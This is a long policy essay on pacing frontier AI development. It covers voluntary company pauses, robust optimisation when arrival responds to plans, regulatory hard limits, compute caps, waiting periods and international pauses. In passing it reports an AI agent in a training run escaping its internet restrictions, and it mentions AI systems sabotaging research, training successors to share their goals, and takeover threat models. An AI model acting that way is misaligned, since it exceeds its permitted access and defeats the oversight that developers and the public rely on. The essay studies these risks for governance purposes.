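A developer can easily promise to stop at a capability that is years away, but stopping may be more expensive when the capability arrives. By then the developer may have more customers, larger compute bills and a product that would sell extremely well. In the earlier example, acting on the threshold cost $1 billion, and the developer's own share of the harm was $2 billion. If the cost of acting has risen to $4 billion, a developer that weighs only its own losses would not act even if it were certain that the threshold had been crossed. Society would still want it to act if the chance that the threshold had been crossed were above 40 per cent.

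Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. Pausing training doesn't affect current sales, but halting the use or sale of an existing model would. Compute commitments make both more expensive, because the company may have to pay for chips it isn't using.

A company can also rewrite a voluntary promise. Three versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A company that is learning about a new technology ought to update its rules, so frequent revision is not evidence of weakening, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show each change. Still, Anthropic writes the rules that restrain it. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust to oversee it, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

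Anthropic limits this problem by promising less in its policy. Zinner says the company's plans for the period of accelerated research include recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and testing the models' alignment more systematically. Anthropic recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Promising better monitoring is easier to honour than promising to stop, but it does less to delay the hazard.

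### Pauses and waiting periods that companies chose

Companies have nevertheless accepted some limits on their own development. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. During the pause, OpenAI also held back the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour, and that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

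Anthropic's limits came two months later, and no incident prompted them. Its chief executive said that delaying pretraining would give the company time to improve security and alignment. The Associated Press quotes him as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Lotz reports that the 14-day wait before a new model can help improve later ones applies to each model that "advances the frontier".

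| Limit | What prompted it | When it ends | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | An agent escaped its internet restrictions | When OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | Very little at the time |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | Concern about unauthorised behaviour | When the model meets OpenAI's standard | Whether the model is on sale |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A general wish for higher standards | In January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with progress | Evaluators inside the company could see whether the run has begun |
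| Anthropic's waiting period | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement | After 14 days for each model | Evaluators could check how researchers use the model |

A capability trigger might not have caused OpenAI's pause, because the problem was a containment failure. Astra had already passed OpenAI's "critical" threshold nearly three weeks earlier.

The company also judged for itself when to resume. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases, which are rigorous, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, as a goal to build towards. Training resumed three days later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names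 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors, appeared only in mid-November. Similar embedded assessments could make a future pause much easier to verify.

Anthropic's limits are easier to verify in principle, since it has begun working with embedded evaluators. Some of the terms are loose, though, so the evaluators would still have to judge which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. The limits are also small. Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only days. But Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would do no pacing alone beyond admitting evaluators. A month later it did a little more, which suggests that financial incentives do not fully determine what a company will do.

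### Staying at the frontier to make it safer

Anthropic's reason for building the technology it fears is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff and customers gives them a reason to match its good practices. Amodei writes that the aim is to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic. He also says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

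He concedes that there is "a real tension here", because the lead that gives Anthropic its influence also speeds up the field. He replies that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz considers that record mixed, since the company has made sacrifices to do the right thing on some occasions but not others.

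The argument depends on how much Anthropic's influence improves safety and how much preparation time is lost. If each month of preparation lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and Anthropic's presence at the frontier brought a dangerous capability forward by five months, its example would have to lower the chance by more than five points to make up for the lost time. Amodei cannot easily dismiss those months, because he wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment work.

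Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of the influence he describes. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI had named its own assessors by mid-November. In between, the White House encouraged similar steps in a voluntary accord with AI companies, so Anthropic's example may not be the only reason OpenAI acted. Nobody has measured how much sooner dangerous capabilities will arrive because Anthropic competes, which has to be weighed against this influence.

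Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own standards are still woefully inadequate, so persuading other companies to match them achieves too little. He also objects that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker there. The second objection adds an option to the comparison, because Anthropic could stay in the field without leading it. Suppose that leading lowers the chance of disaster by six percentage points through influence but brings dangerous capabilities forward by five months, while following a little way behind lowers it by four points and brings them forward by one month. If each month of earlier arrival adds one point of risk, leading reduces the risk by one point overall and following reduces it by three.

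## How can robust methods be adapted to an arrival that responds to the plan?

Whether a company should lead, follow or slow down depends on how far each choice moves the arrival date, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. Robust methods can still help if analysts treat this effect, rather than the date itself, as the unknown. They can test strategies against a list of response functions, each of which gives an arrival date for every strategy, instead of testing them all against the same list of dates.

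### Four ways arrival could respond

In the earlier example, a government's loss from slowing AI development was 70 if the capability arrived early and 20 if it arrived late. Its loss from not slowing was 60 with early arrival and 10 with late arrival. Two strategies and two possible dates give four response functions. The table shows the loss under each, with the regret in brackets.

| How arrival responds | Slow development | Do not slow |
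|---|---|---|
| Always early | 70 (10) | 60 (0) |
| Always late | 20 (10) | 10 (0) |
| Early unless slowed | 20 (0) | 60 (40) |
| Early only if slowed | 70 (60) | 10 (0) |
| Largest regret, all four responses | 60 | 40 |
| Largest regret without "early only if slowed" | 10 | 40 |

The original analysis included only "always early" and "always late", so slowing seemed to have drawbacks and no benefits. When all four responses are included, not slowing still has the smallest maximum regret, because slowing might cause the early arrival it was meant to prevent. If "early only if slowed" is excluded, slowing has the smallest maximum regret. The choice therefore depends on whether slowing could plausibly prompt enough racing to bring arrival forward.

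That would take a very strong reaction. Let *A* be the arrival date without a slowdown, *m* the delay if nobody reacts and *ρ* the share of that delay that rivals cancel. Then

arrival with slowing = *A* + *m* × (1 − *ρ*)

Suppose safeguards will be ready in month 36 and a slowdown would delay the capability by 12 months if nobody reacted. If the capability would otherwise arrive in month 30, slowing gives the safeguards enough time as long as rivals cancel no more than half of the delay. If it would otherwise arrive in month 40, the safeguards would already be ready in time, and slowing would change that only if rivals cancelled the whole delay and brought the arrival forward by more than four further months. In the two patent-race models, rivals either cancelled a fifth of the delay or added to it. Slowing would make the capability arrive earlier only through a cause that those models leave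 out, such as a rival government treating the slowdown as its chance to overtake.

This version also makes scenario discovery more useful. If analysts search over *A*, *m* and *ρ*, they may find that a plan fails when rivals cancel more than half of the delay. This condition is outside the plan, unlike early arrival, which the plan itself can affect. It also gives analysts a reason to consider rivals' reactions as well as faster safeguards. The study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies described earlier similarly treated how easily technology spreads among users as uncertain.

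Maximum regret takes no account of how unlikely a response is. A government willing to use rough probabilities can do better. If *r* is the probability of "early unless slowed" and *w* the probability of "early only if slowed", slowing has the lower expected loss when

*r* − *w* > 0.2

This is equivalent to the earlier condition, because *r* − *w* is the amount by which slowing reduces the probability of early arrival. A government that thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a perverse response should slow down if it thinks slowing has more than a 25 per cent chance of working.

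### Uncertainty sets that move with the decision

Robust optimisation is a more mathematical relative of robust decision making. It looks for the decision with the least bad worst case over a set of possible values. Analysts normally fix that set in advance, but they can also let it depend on the decision. If *x* is the decision, *u* stands for the uncertain quantities and *U*(*x*) is the set of values they could take once the planner has chosen *x*, the task is to

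minimise over *x* the value of: max over *u* in *U*(*x*) of Loss(*x*, *u*)

where *U*(*x*) = {*u* : *Au* ≤ *b* + *Dx*}

Each row of the inequality puts a limit on the uncertain quantities, and *D* gives the distance that each decision moves the limit. For a sea wall and the height of the sea, *D* is zero. For AI, suppose that a capability will arrive in 24 to 60 months and that a slowdown would push both limits back by 12. With *x* equal to 1 for slowing and 0 for not slowing, the set is

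24 + 12*x* ≤ *u* ≤ 60 + 12*x*

If slowing instead brought the earliest possible date forward by six months, the lower limit would be 24 − 6*x*. Much of the dispute about racing is over whether this number in *D* is positive or negative.

*Optimization under Variable Uncertainty* (Sharma, 2020) uses a small road network to show why planners should consider a plan together with measures that reduce uncertainty. Any road may turn out up to 50 per cent longer than expected, but the total lengthening can't exceed the equivalent of one road at its worst. The normally shortest route has a length of 95 but could reach 127. An analyst using ordinary robust methods would pick a route of 97.4 that could reach only 110.15. If the traveller can also pay to remove four fifths of the uncertainty from one road, the best choice is a different route, with a normal length of 95.3 and a worst case of 108.1.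 Without that payment its worst case would be 127.3, so an analyst who chose the route before considering the payment would miss this combination. Similarly, an AI plan that relies on late arrival may look too fragile until planners pair it with a measure that makes early arrival less likely.

Decisions can affect uncertainty in other ways too. Zhang and Feng, in *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, separate three effects, and AI policy has examples of each:

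- A decision can change the values that are possible. A cap on research compute, for instance, changes the range of likely arrival dates.
- It can determine which uncertainties matter at all. If a company never publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it doesn't matter how quickly strangers could strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy.
- It can determine when the planner learns something. Placing evaluators inside a company doesn't change what its models can do, but it may reveal a dangerous capability months before release.

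Separating these effects can prevent needless caution. Lappas and Gounaris (2018), in *Robust Optimization for Decision-making under Endogenous Uncertainty*, point out that a fixed uncertainty set makes planners protect against uncertainties that their own decisions have made irrelevant. A plan that keeps model weights secret shouldn't include preparations for altered public copies, though it should allow for theft.

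Zhang and Feng also distinguish between when an uncertain quantity takes its value and when someone observes it, and say that almost all earlier work assumed the two happen together. Capability triggers often rest on the same assumption. But a model may have a dangerous capability for months before anyone tests for it, and those months use up lead time.

A company can build a small pilot plant to find out how well a large one would work. The pilot narrows the range of likely results, so the company can choose its large plant with more confidence. A small AI training run can do the same for a large one, but a run that teaches a company what a larger model could do may also help it build that model sooner.

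### What the extra realism costs

These problems can be very hard to solve. Sharma proves that the general version is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The difficulty comes from multiplying the decision by another unknown, which measures how much the worst case would change if a limit on the uncertainty were relaxed slightly. If every decision is a yes or a no, a standard trick replaces each product with a few linear inequalities, and ordinary software can often solve the result. Feng, Feng and Zhang (2020) note in *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* that continuous decisions lead to a much less convenient, nonconvex problem, in which a solution can be better than all its neighbours without being the best overall.

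An AI planner can therefore simplify the work by comparing a few caps, say at 15, 30 and 45 per cent of compute, instead of searching for the best percentage. Plans with many stages are harder because, as Zhang and Feng explain, the usual tree of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities and of decisions that affect them. Ten events with two outcomes each give 1,024 branches. Researchers reduce the work by fixing the form of later decisions in advance, for example as a simple function of what the planner has observed. But a government with five strategies and a few thousand response functions can simulate every combination, so its main difficulty is knowing which response functions to include.

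### When the size of the effect is unknown

Sharma also considers planners who don't know how strongly their decision affects the uncertainty. If they have only a range for the effect, they can take the worst case over that range as well. If they can give rough probabilities to a few possible effects, they can find the worst case under each and average the results. Averaging suits response functions because a planner may have some idea how likely a racing response is without being able to give odds for every date.

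Taking the worst case over the whole range can mislead. In Sharma's version, the planner knows the limits on uncertainty after acting but not how much wider they would be otherwise, so the worst case makes acting look as useful as it could be. Two governments could both believe that a slowdown would reduce the harm from AI by somewhere between 0 and 20 and still get opposite advice.

| What the government is sure of | Worst harm if it slows | Worst harm if it does not | Apparent benefit of slowing |
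|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with a slowdown would be 30 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Harm without a slowdown would be 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Regret avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between the strategies' outcomes. If slowing causes a loss of 5, both governments would calculate a largest regret of 5 for slowing and 15 for not slowing. A planner who is unsure how arrival responds to the plan therefore has a good reason to compare strategies by regret rather than by their worst outcomes.

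### A hard limit for a developer that knows more

So far the planner has been unsure how rivals will react. A regulator may also be unsure what the developer knows and wants, which was the difficulty with Anthropic's acceleration threshold. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) look for rules that work well despite this uncertainty about the developer.

In the model, a firm develops a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful, and nobody can undo the development. The level of development could stand for the computing power used in training. The firm and a regulator both learn about the technology as development proceeds, but the firm learns at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, perhaps because others would bear part of the harm. The regulator can tax or subsidise development, or forbid it beyond some point. It wants the rule with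 the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm learns and however willing the firm is to take risks.

The regulator should allow further development free of charge up to a hard limit and prohibit it beyond that. It should set the limit at the point where it would stop if it ran the project itself with only its own information, and move the limit as it learns more.

The proof has two parts. First, the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can do better than direct control by the regulator. Second, the hard limit always does at least as well as direct control. If the firm goes to the limit, the result is the same as under direct control. If the firm stops earlier, it has seen enough to want to stop despite its greater appetite for risk, so a regulator with the same information would have wanted to stop too.

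A tax can fail badly because of what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each step that passes without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, which is enough for it to continue but not enough to make continuing good for society. Suppose, with invented figures, that each unit of development gains the firm 1 if the technology is safe and costs it 1 if the technology is harmful. Society gains and loses the same amounts, plus an extra loss of 0.1 × *l*² if the technology is harmful, where *l* is the level. A firm that puts the chance of safety at 60 per cent expects to gain 0.2 from every further unit, however far it goes. With the same belief, society's expected gain is

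0.2*l* − 0.04*l*²

This is highest at a level of 2.5, and by level 20 it is a loss of 12. A tax slightly above 0.2 per unit would stop this firm. But if the firm's private tests raised its estimate to 65 per cent, it would expect to gain 0.3 per unit and would carry on despite the tax, while society would still want it to stop at about 4.3. A hard limit stops the firm in both cases. But it also stops a firm with excellent private evidence of safety, because the regulator can't tell that firm from one that is only weakly optimistic.

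A small difference in a firm's risk aversion can determine whether a tax protects the regulator from arbitrarily bad results. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, a regulator with a risk aversion of 2 relies on a tax that rises in proportion to development. The regulator's worst result has a floor if the firm's risk aversion is 1.6, but if it is 1.4, the worst result gets worse without limit as more powerful technology becomes possible.

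The hard limit is also the only robust rule in the model that a regulator will want to keep without binding itself in advance. Under other rules, a firm might stop early, hoping to persuade the regulator to relax them. An early stop under the hard limit is a sign that the firm has seen something worrying, so the regulator has no reason to be more lenient. The limit should move only when the regulator's own evidence changes. For AI, that evidence may arrive slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a regulator learns something fairly predictable from each group of patients in a drug trial, but may learn little about AI unless it pays for its own research.

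A later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), adds time to the model and lets people learn by waiting as well as by developing the technology. The best guarantee then comes from limiting how far the firm can scale up in each period, and the regulator again adjusts the limit as it learns. The result still holds if waiting also gives people time to make a harmful technology safe, even if this is harder at larger scales.

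Both papers model a single firm, so neither includes a rival that speeds up because the firm has reached its limit. *Robust Technology Regulation* represents an arms race by making the firm more willing to take risks. If the limit applied to one company among several, any of the four responses in the table could occur, including "early only if slowed". The guarantee is much more relevant to a rule that covers every developer able to reach the capability, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave international coordination to future work.

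### Triggers that allow for a reaction

The same reasoning can improve the design of triggers, although the case for this is still theoretical. One change is to watch inputs as well as capabilities. In the earlier plan, a trigger fired at an 8-hour time horizon, the hazard began at 64 hours and the safeguard took 12 months. The doubling time then fell from 7 months to 3.6 because rivals reacted to the trigger. If the government could restore the 7-month doubling time by capping research compute, the safeguard would be ready before the hazard began, provided the cap took effect within about nine and a half months of the trigger.

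A government that watched only time horizons might wait for two doublings, or 7.2 months, before it was confident that the pace had changed. It would then have little more than two months to impose the cap. If it also watched for changes in chip orders or a sudden shift of compute from customers to research, it might detect the reaction within a month and have more than eight months left.

Better algorithms can speed up progress without new chips, so monitoring inputs alone is not enough. Planners can monitor both inputs and capabilities and act on whichever signal comes first, though this produces more false alarms.

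Planners should also test lead times against the pace they might face after a trigger fires. With three doublings between trigger and hazard, a doubling time of two months leaves six months of warning. Setting the trigger lower adds less warning than it seems to, because rivals then speed up sooner too. Doing part of the work in advance doesn't have this drawback. If the government could complete eight of the 12 months of work beforehand by passing the necessary laws, hiring staff and signing contracts, it could finish the rest in time even with a doubling time of 1.4 months.

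Preparation of this kind can still send developers a signal. They can learn what to expect from a law that names a threshold, which gives them much more reason to hurry than a trained inspection team does.

### Plans that bind several developers

A trigger that applies to several developers at once deals with the racing response. Suppose the government in the four-response example can arrange a joint slowdown. The slowdown stops rivals from racing, but it adds 15 to the government's losses instead of 10 because negotiation and inspection are expensive.

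| How arrival responds | Loss from a joint slowdown | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always early | 75 | 15 |
| Always late | 25 | 15 |
| Early unless slowed | 25 | 5 |
| Early only if one side slows alone | 25 | 15 |

A joint slowdown has a largest regret of 15, compared with 60 for slowing alone and 40 for not slowing. It is not the best choice under any of the four responses, just as building in stages was never the best choice for the sea wall, but it is never far from the best.

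This depends on the other parties keeping their word. If they sign the agreement and then race in secret, the loss under the last response rises to 75 and the regret to 65, which is worse than if the government had slowed alone. The plan therefore needs to treat their compliance as uncertain and include a trigger for a breach as well as one for the capability.

Analysts should also calculate each partner's results separately, because an agreement that looks robust in total might still collapse if one partner can gain by leaving. Suppose an agreement cuts developer A's expected loss from 50 to 20 and developer B's from 50 to 40. Both gain, and the total falls from 100 to 60. But if B could cut its loss to 30 by leaving while A kept to the agreement, it would have a reason to do so. To keep B in, A would have to offer it something worth more than 10, such as access to safety research or computing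 power, and A would still be much better off than without an agreement.

Any list of reactions that analysts draw up will miss some, but games in which people play rival companies and governments can help fill the gaps. In *Intelligence Rising*, for example, a player signed a treaty and then secretly broke it, a response that a simple model could easily omit. Analysts can't use such games to establish how likely a reaction is, because the players face none of the real consequences.

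Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, catalogue 28 guides and games and 16 software tools for planners. They find that games introduce people to deep uncertainty and help groups learn together, but can't guide an analysis by themselves. Their review doesn't assess using games to discover how rivals might react. They also find that the software still has difficulty with large problems, a limitation that will matter more as analysts add parties and responses.

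### If nobody knows how arrival responds

The main objection to this approach is that people know response functions no better than they know arrival dates, and may know them less well. Everyone will eventually find out when a capability arrived, but nobody will observe what would have happened under a strategy the government rejected. If the government slows development and the capability arrives late, it can't tell whether the slowdown worked or the capability would have been late anyway. If the capability arrives early, the government can't tell whether the slowdown was useless or harmful.

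Going back to fixed arrival dates doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it means assuming that the plan has no effect on when the capabilities arrive. Under that assumption, every slowdown looks pointless. An analyst who is unsure how arrival responds to the plan has more reason to test several possible responses than to assume there is none.

It also helps to compare how much each kind of ignorance adds to the expected loss. Suppose the chance of "always early" is 40 per cent, the chance of "always late" is 40 per cent and the chance of "early unless slowed" is 20 per cent. Slowing and not slowing then both have an expected loss of 40. A perfect forecast of the date without a slowdown would let the government reduce this to 36. Knowing whether a slowdown would work would let it reduce the loss to 32, even without a forecast. The forecast becomes more valuable if a perverse response is also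 possible, because a late date would then be a warning against slowing. But in this example the forecast can never be worth more than knowing the response, because the response alone determines the best choice.

Planners can learn a little about how rivals will respond by trying small measures first. Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week training delay give outsiders a chance to see whether rivals copy a short pause, ignore it or hurry to take advantage of it. Zhang and Feng describe how to include such experiments in an optimisation, with each one chosen based on the results of the last. The results would be hard to extend to a long pause, since a rival that ignores a two-week pause might react strongly to a year-long one.

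A government can prepare inspectors, secure data centres and safeguards that are quick to deploy without waiting for that evidence. These reduce the harm from early arrival under all four responses, provided that preparing them doesn't speed up development. They also make slowing harder to justify. If they halved the extra loss from early arrival, from 50 to 25, *r* − *w* would have to exceed 0.4 instead of 0.2 for slowing to be worthwhile. Of these choices, slowing without the preparations depends most on how rivals react, so a government considering it needs an estimate of that reaction more than a better forecast of the arrival date.

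## Should a plan wait for capability triggers or limit the pace from the start?

If decisions can affect when a dangerous capability arrives, planners have to choose whether to slow development now or wait for a warning. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes conditional pacing, which applies only while some condition holds, from unconditional pacing, which applies throughout. For example, a ban on training models past a danger threshold is conditional, while a 10 per cent cap on research compute is unconditional, although regulators could still adjust it occasionally.

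The choice depends partly on two abilities that Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls risk evaluation and capability restraint. A conditional plan needs both, because someone has to recognise the danger and then manage to stop in time. An unconditional limit relies less on evaluation, but people give up the benefits of faster development before anyone has shown that there is a danger.

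### Blocking models at a threshold

In his November essay, Amodei outlines an American law that relies mainly on conditional measures. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would check the safeguards. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. In particular, Amodei wants the government to hold back models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to go further and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from liability.

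The appeal of waiting for triggers is that development can go at full speed while it is safe. Soon after July's open letter on pacing, the AI Futures Project called a limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might allow at most 1 per cent a month. Three companies at that limit would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent in about 17 months. The group's example has roughly the same total risk, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

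The group also argued that a fixed compute cap creates most of its delay too early, while AI is still relatively weak. Extra months are worth more later, when each month is riskier and AI systems can help with safety research. A risk limit would also reward precautions other than delay, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor.

By late November, members of the group were arguing against starting this way. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control, and must halt if it can't. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to show this for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, so Westover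 expects companies to continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. The standard of proof is also hard to meet. An auditor who is 80 per cent sure that a model is safe would need evidence about 25 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one to become 99 per cent sure.

Westover thinks the rule would be a mistake even if auditors had a perfect test for dangerous deployments. Someone could steal a company's algorithms before it deployed anything, and a company that waits until the last moment to slow down may find that it is less able to do so than it thought. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now. Amodei's version is less vulnerable to theft because it covers training and security as well as deployment, but it depends just as much on judging risk correctly. Lifland still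 supports giving the government the power to block models, arguing that this is better than trusting the companies.

### Capping research compute

A cap on research compute requires no judgement about whether a particular model is dangerous. In the design by Larsen and Dean, each company records every job that runs on its chips and identifies those that help improve capabilities, including safety work with that side effect. It then publishes the share of compute given to each use, and an outside auditor verifies the figures. In one example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

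Under the full proposal, companies would make a disclosure every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they didn't count as capabilities work. They could start by including the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California AI law. Larsen and Dean would later move the figures to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

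The main difficulty in limiting the pace is deciding which activities count as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a definition that is too broad to one that is too narrow, since one missed category could let a company carry on as before. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but would leave it no compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests setting aside compute for safety research and requiring companies to publish the code and results. A company that secretly used this compute for capabilities would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's real production code under this rule, which would make the safety work less useful.

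Companies could also evade a cap by buying training data that another firm had generated with AI, or training on records of customers' use. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers such limits fairly easy to evade. Larsen and Dean accept that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company under a 15 per cent cap could use 21 per cent, which is two fifths more than the rule allows but about a third of the 64 per cent in the example.

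### Making new models wait

Amodei also proposes a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. He doesn't want to stop companies from using AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, which they have done for years. But he considers it dangerous for AI systems to build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. His compromise is the 60- to 90-day waiting period described earlier, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

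A wait has some advantages over a cap. It has little effect unless AI is speeding up research, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object. It also postpones the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. And as the AI Futures Project notes, the public might get to use a model before its developer could use it for research.

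The rule causes only a modest delay in the estimates given earlier, and it is harder to verify than it looks. Auditors would have to confirm that no restricted model was running on any of the company's chips, including undeclared ones, and that the company wasn't using a rival's public model for the same work. Lifland therefore thinks waiting periods need compute disclosures too.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal use of new models to reallocating compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) reply that compute caps are about as good or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and delaying internal use has more lasting benefits. They think the choice is close enough that political feasibility should decide it.

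### Pausing to negotiate

Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead could last. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely, and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

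The AI Futures Project estimates American companies' lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and ideas. An international agreement could gain years, or even decades.

The government could order a domestic pause fairly simply by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, although companies might stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers could still make existing models more efficient. An international pause would be much harder to verify. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, reports that the technical tools are not ready, so a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and checking them with inspectors and satellites.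 Better tools would let the data centres reopen, so developing those tools is worthwhile for anyone who wants the option of a pause.

### The case against slowing

Opponents of slowing point first to the benefits people would lose. Amodei himself expects AI to contribute enormously to medicine, science and reducing poverty. A short delay to those benefits is easy to justify if the alternative is a serious risk of losing them forever. Suppose people would lose one year of benefits from a pause and 500 years of benefits from a catastrophe. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points.

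The calculation changes if development might never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, and that a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. With a 5 per cent chance that a pause ended development permanently, the expected loss would rise to about 26 years of benefits, and the pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) considers the risk of a very long stop low, because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. A low risk seems more plausible for a cap than for a pause, because a capped company can keep earning money from its customers.

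Competition with China is the other common reason not to slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work. Parrack replies that the American advantage in compute would let the United States recover. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. Racing also might not protect the lead if China can steal the results. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace would recover some of that time if haste caused the incidents behind them.

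Other critics doubt that restraint would hold, because research might move to countries with looser rules. They also argue that safety researchers who could study only older models might learn little about newer ones. Both arguments are stronger against a long international ban than against a domestic cap, which leaves safety researchers with access to the latest models.

A regulator may also be able to reduce risk without slowing development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a regulator that can take compute for safety research either from capabilities research or from customers. If development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. A 25 per cent chance falls to 14 per cent. The best rule tested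 that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it doesn't test a long pause, and it assumes that more compute reliably produces useful safety knowledge.

### What each approach depends on

| Approach | What the planner must know | If the planner misjudges where danger begins | What rivals can verify |
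|---|---|---|---|
| Block models at a threshold | Where danger begins and whether safeguards are good enough | The block comes too late or stops a safe model | Releases are public, but training and internal use require inside access |
| Cap research compute | How strongly progress depends on compute | Development has slowed, perhaps by too little or for no reason | Compute shares, if auditors can see all the chips |
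| Make new models wait | How much new models speed up research | Research has slowed, mostly if AI was speeding it up | Which models do research, if auditors can see all the chips |
| Pause and negotiate | Whether rivals will join and how long safety will take | People lose years of benefits if danger was distant | Whether data centres have closed |
| Do not slow | That safeguards will be ready in time | There may be no time to correct the mistake | No restraint to verify |

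Thresholds and input limits differ most in the third column. Suppose a government blocks models at a 64-hour time horizon, but models become dangerous at 16 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the block comes 7.2 months late. A cap already in force would have delayed the 16-hour models even though the government didn't know they were dangerous. If models instead become dangerous at 256 hours, the threshold is the smaller mistake, because companies developed freely until they reached 64 hours, whereas the cap would have slowed them from the start.

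So far, thresholds appear hard to judge, since METR and Anthropic could not settle whether the company had crossed its own in July. A planner can also misjudge how strict a cap should be, but a poorly set cap will usually still cause some delay. That is a reason to begin with a moderate cap that covers every leading developer, and to use thresholds to decide when to tighten it. Leicht similarly recommends preparing input limits, safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and using them in sequence.

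### The overhang objection

Under limits on AI development, companies may keep buying chips or finding better algorithms that they aren't allowed to use, then use them all at once when the limits end. This stored progress is called an overhang, and critics argue that the sudden jump in capabilities could be more dangerous than steady development.

A simple model shows how large it could be. Suppose that effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from more chips and threefold from better algorithms, and that developers train no new models for two years. If the supply of chips keeps growing, they will have 16 times as many at the end. At the normal pace, a 16-fold increase in effective compute takes

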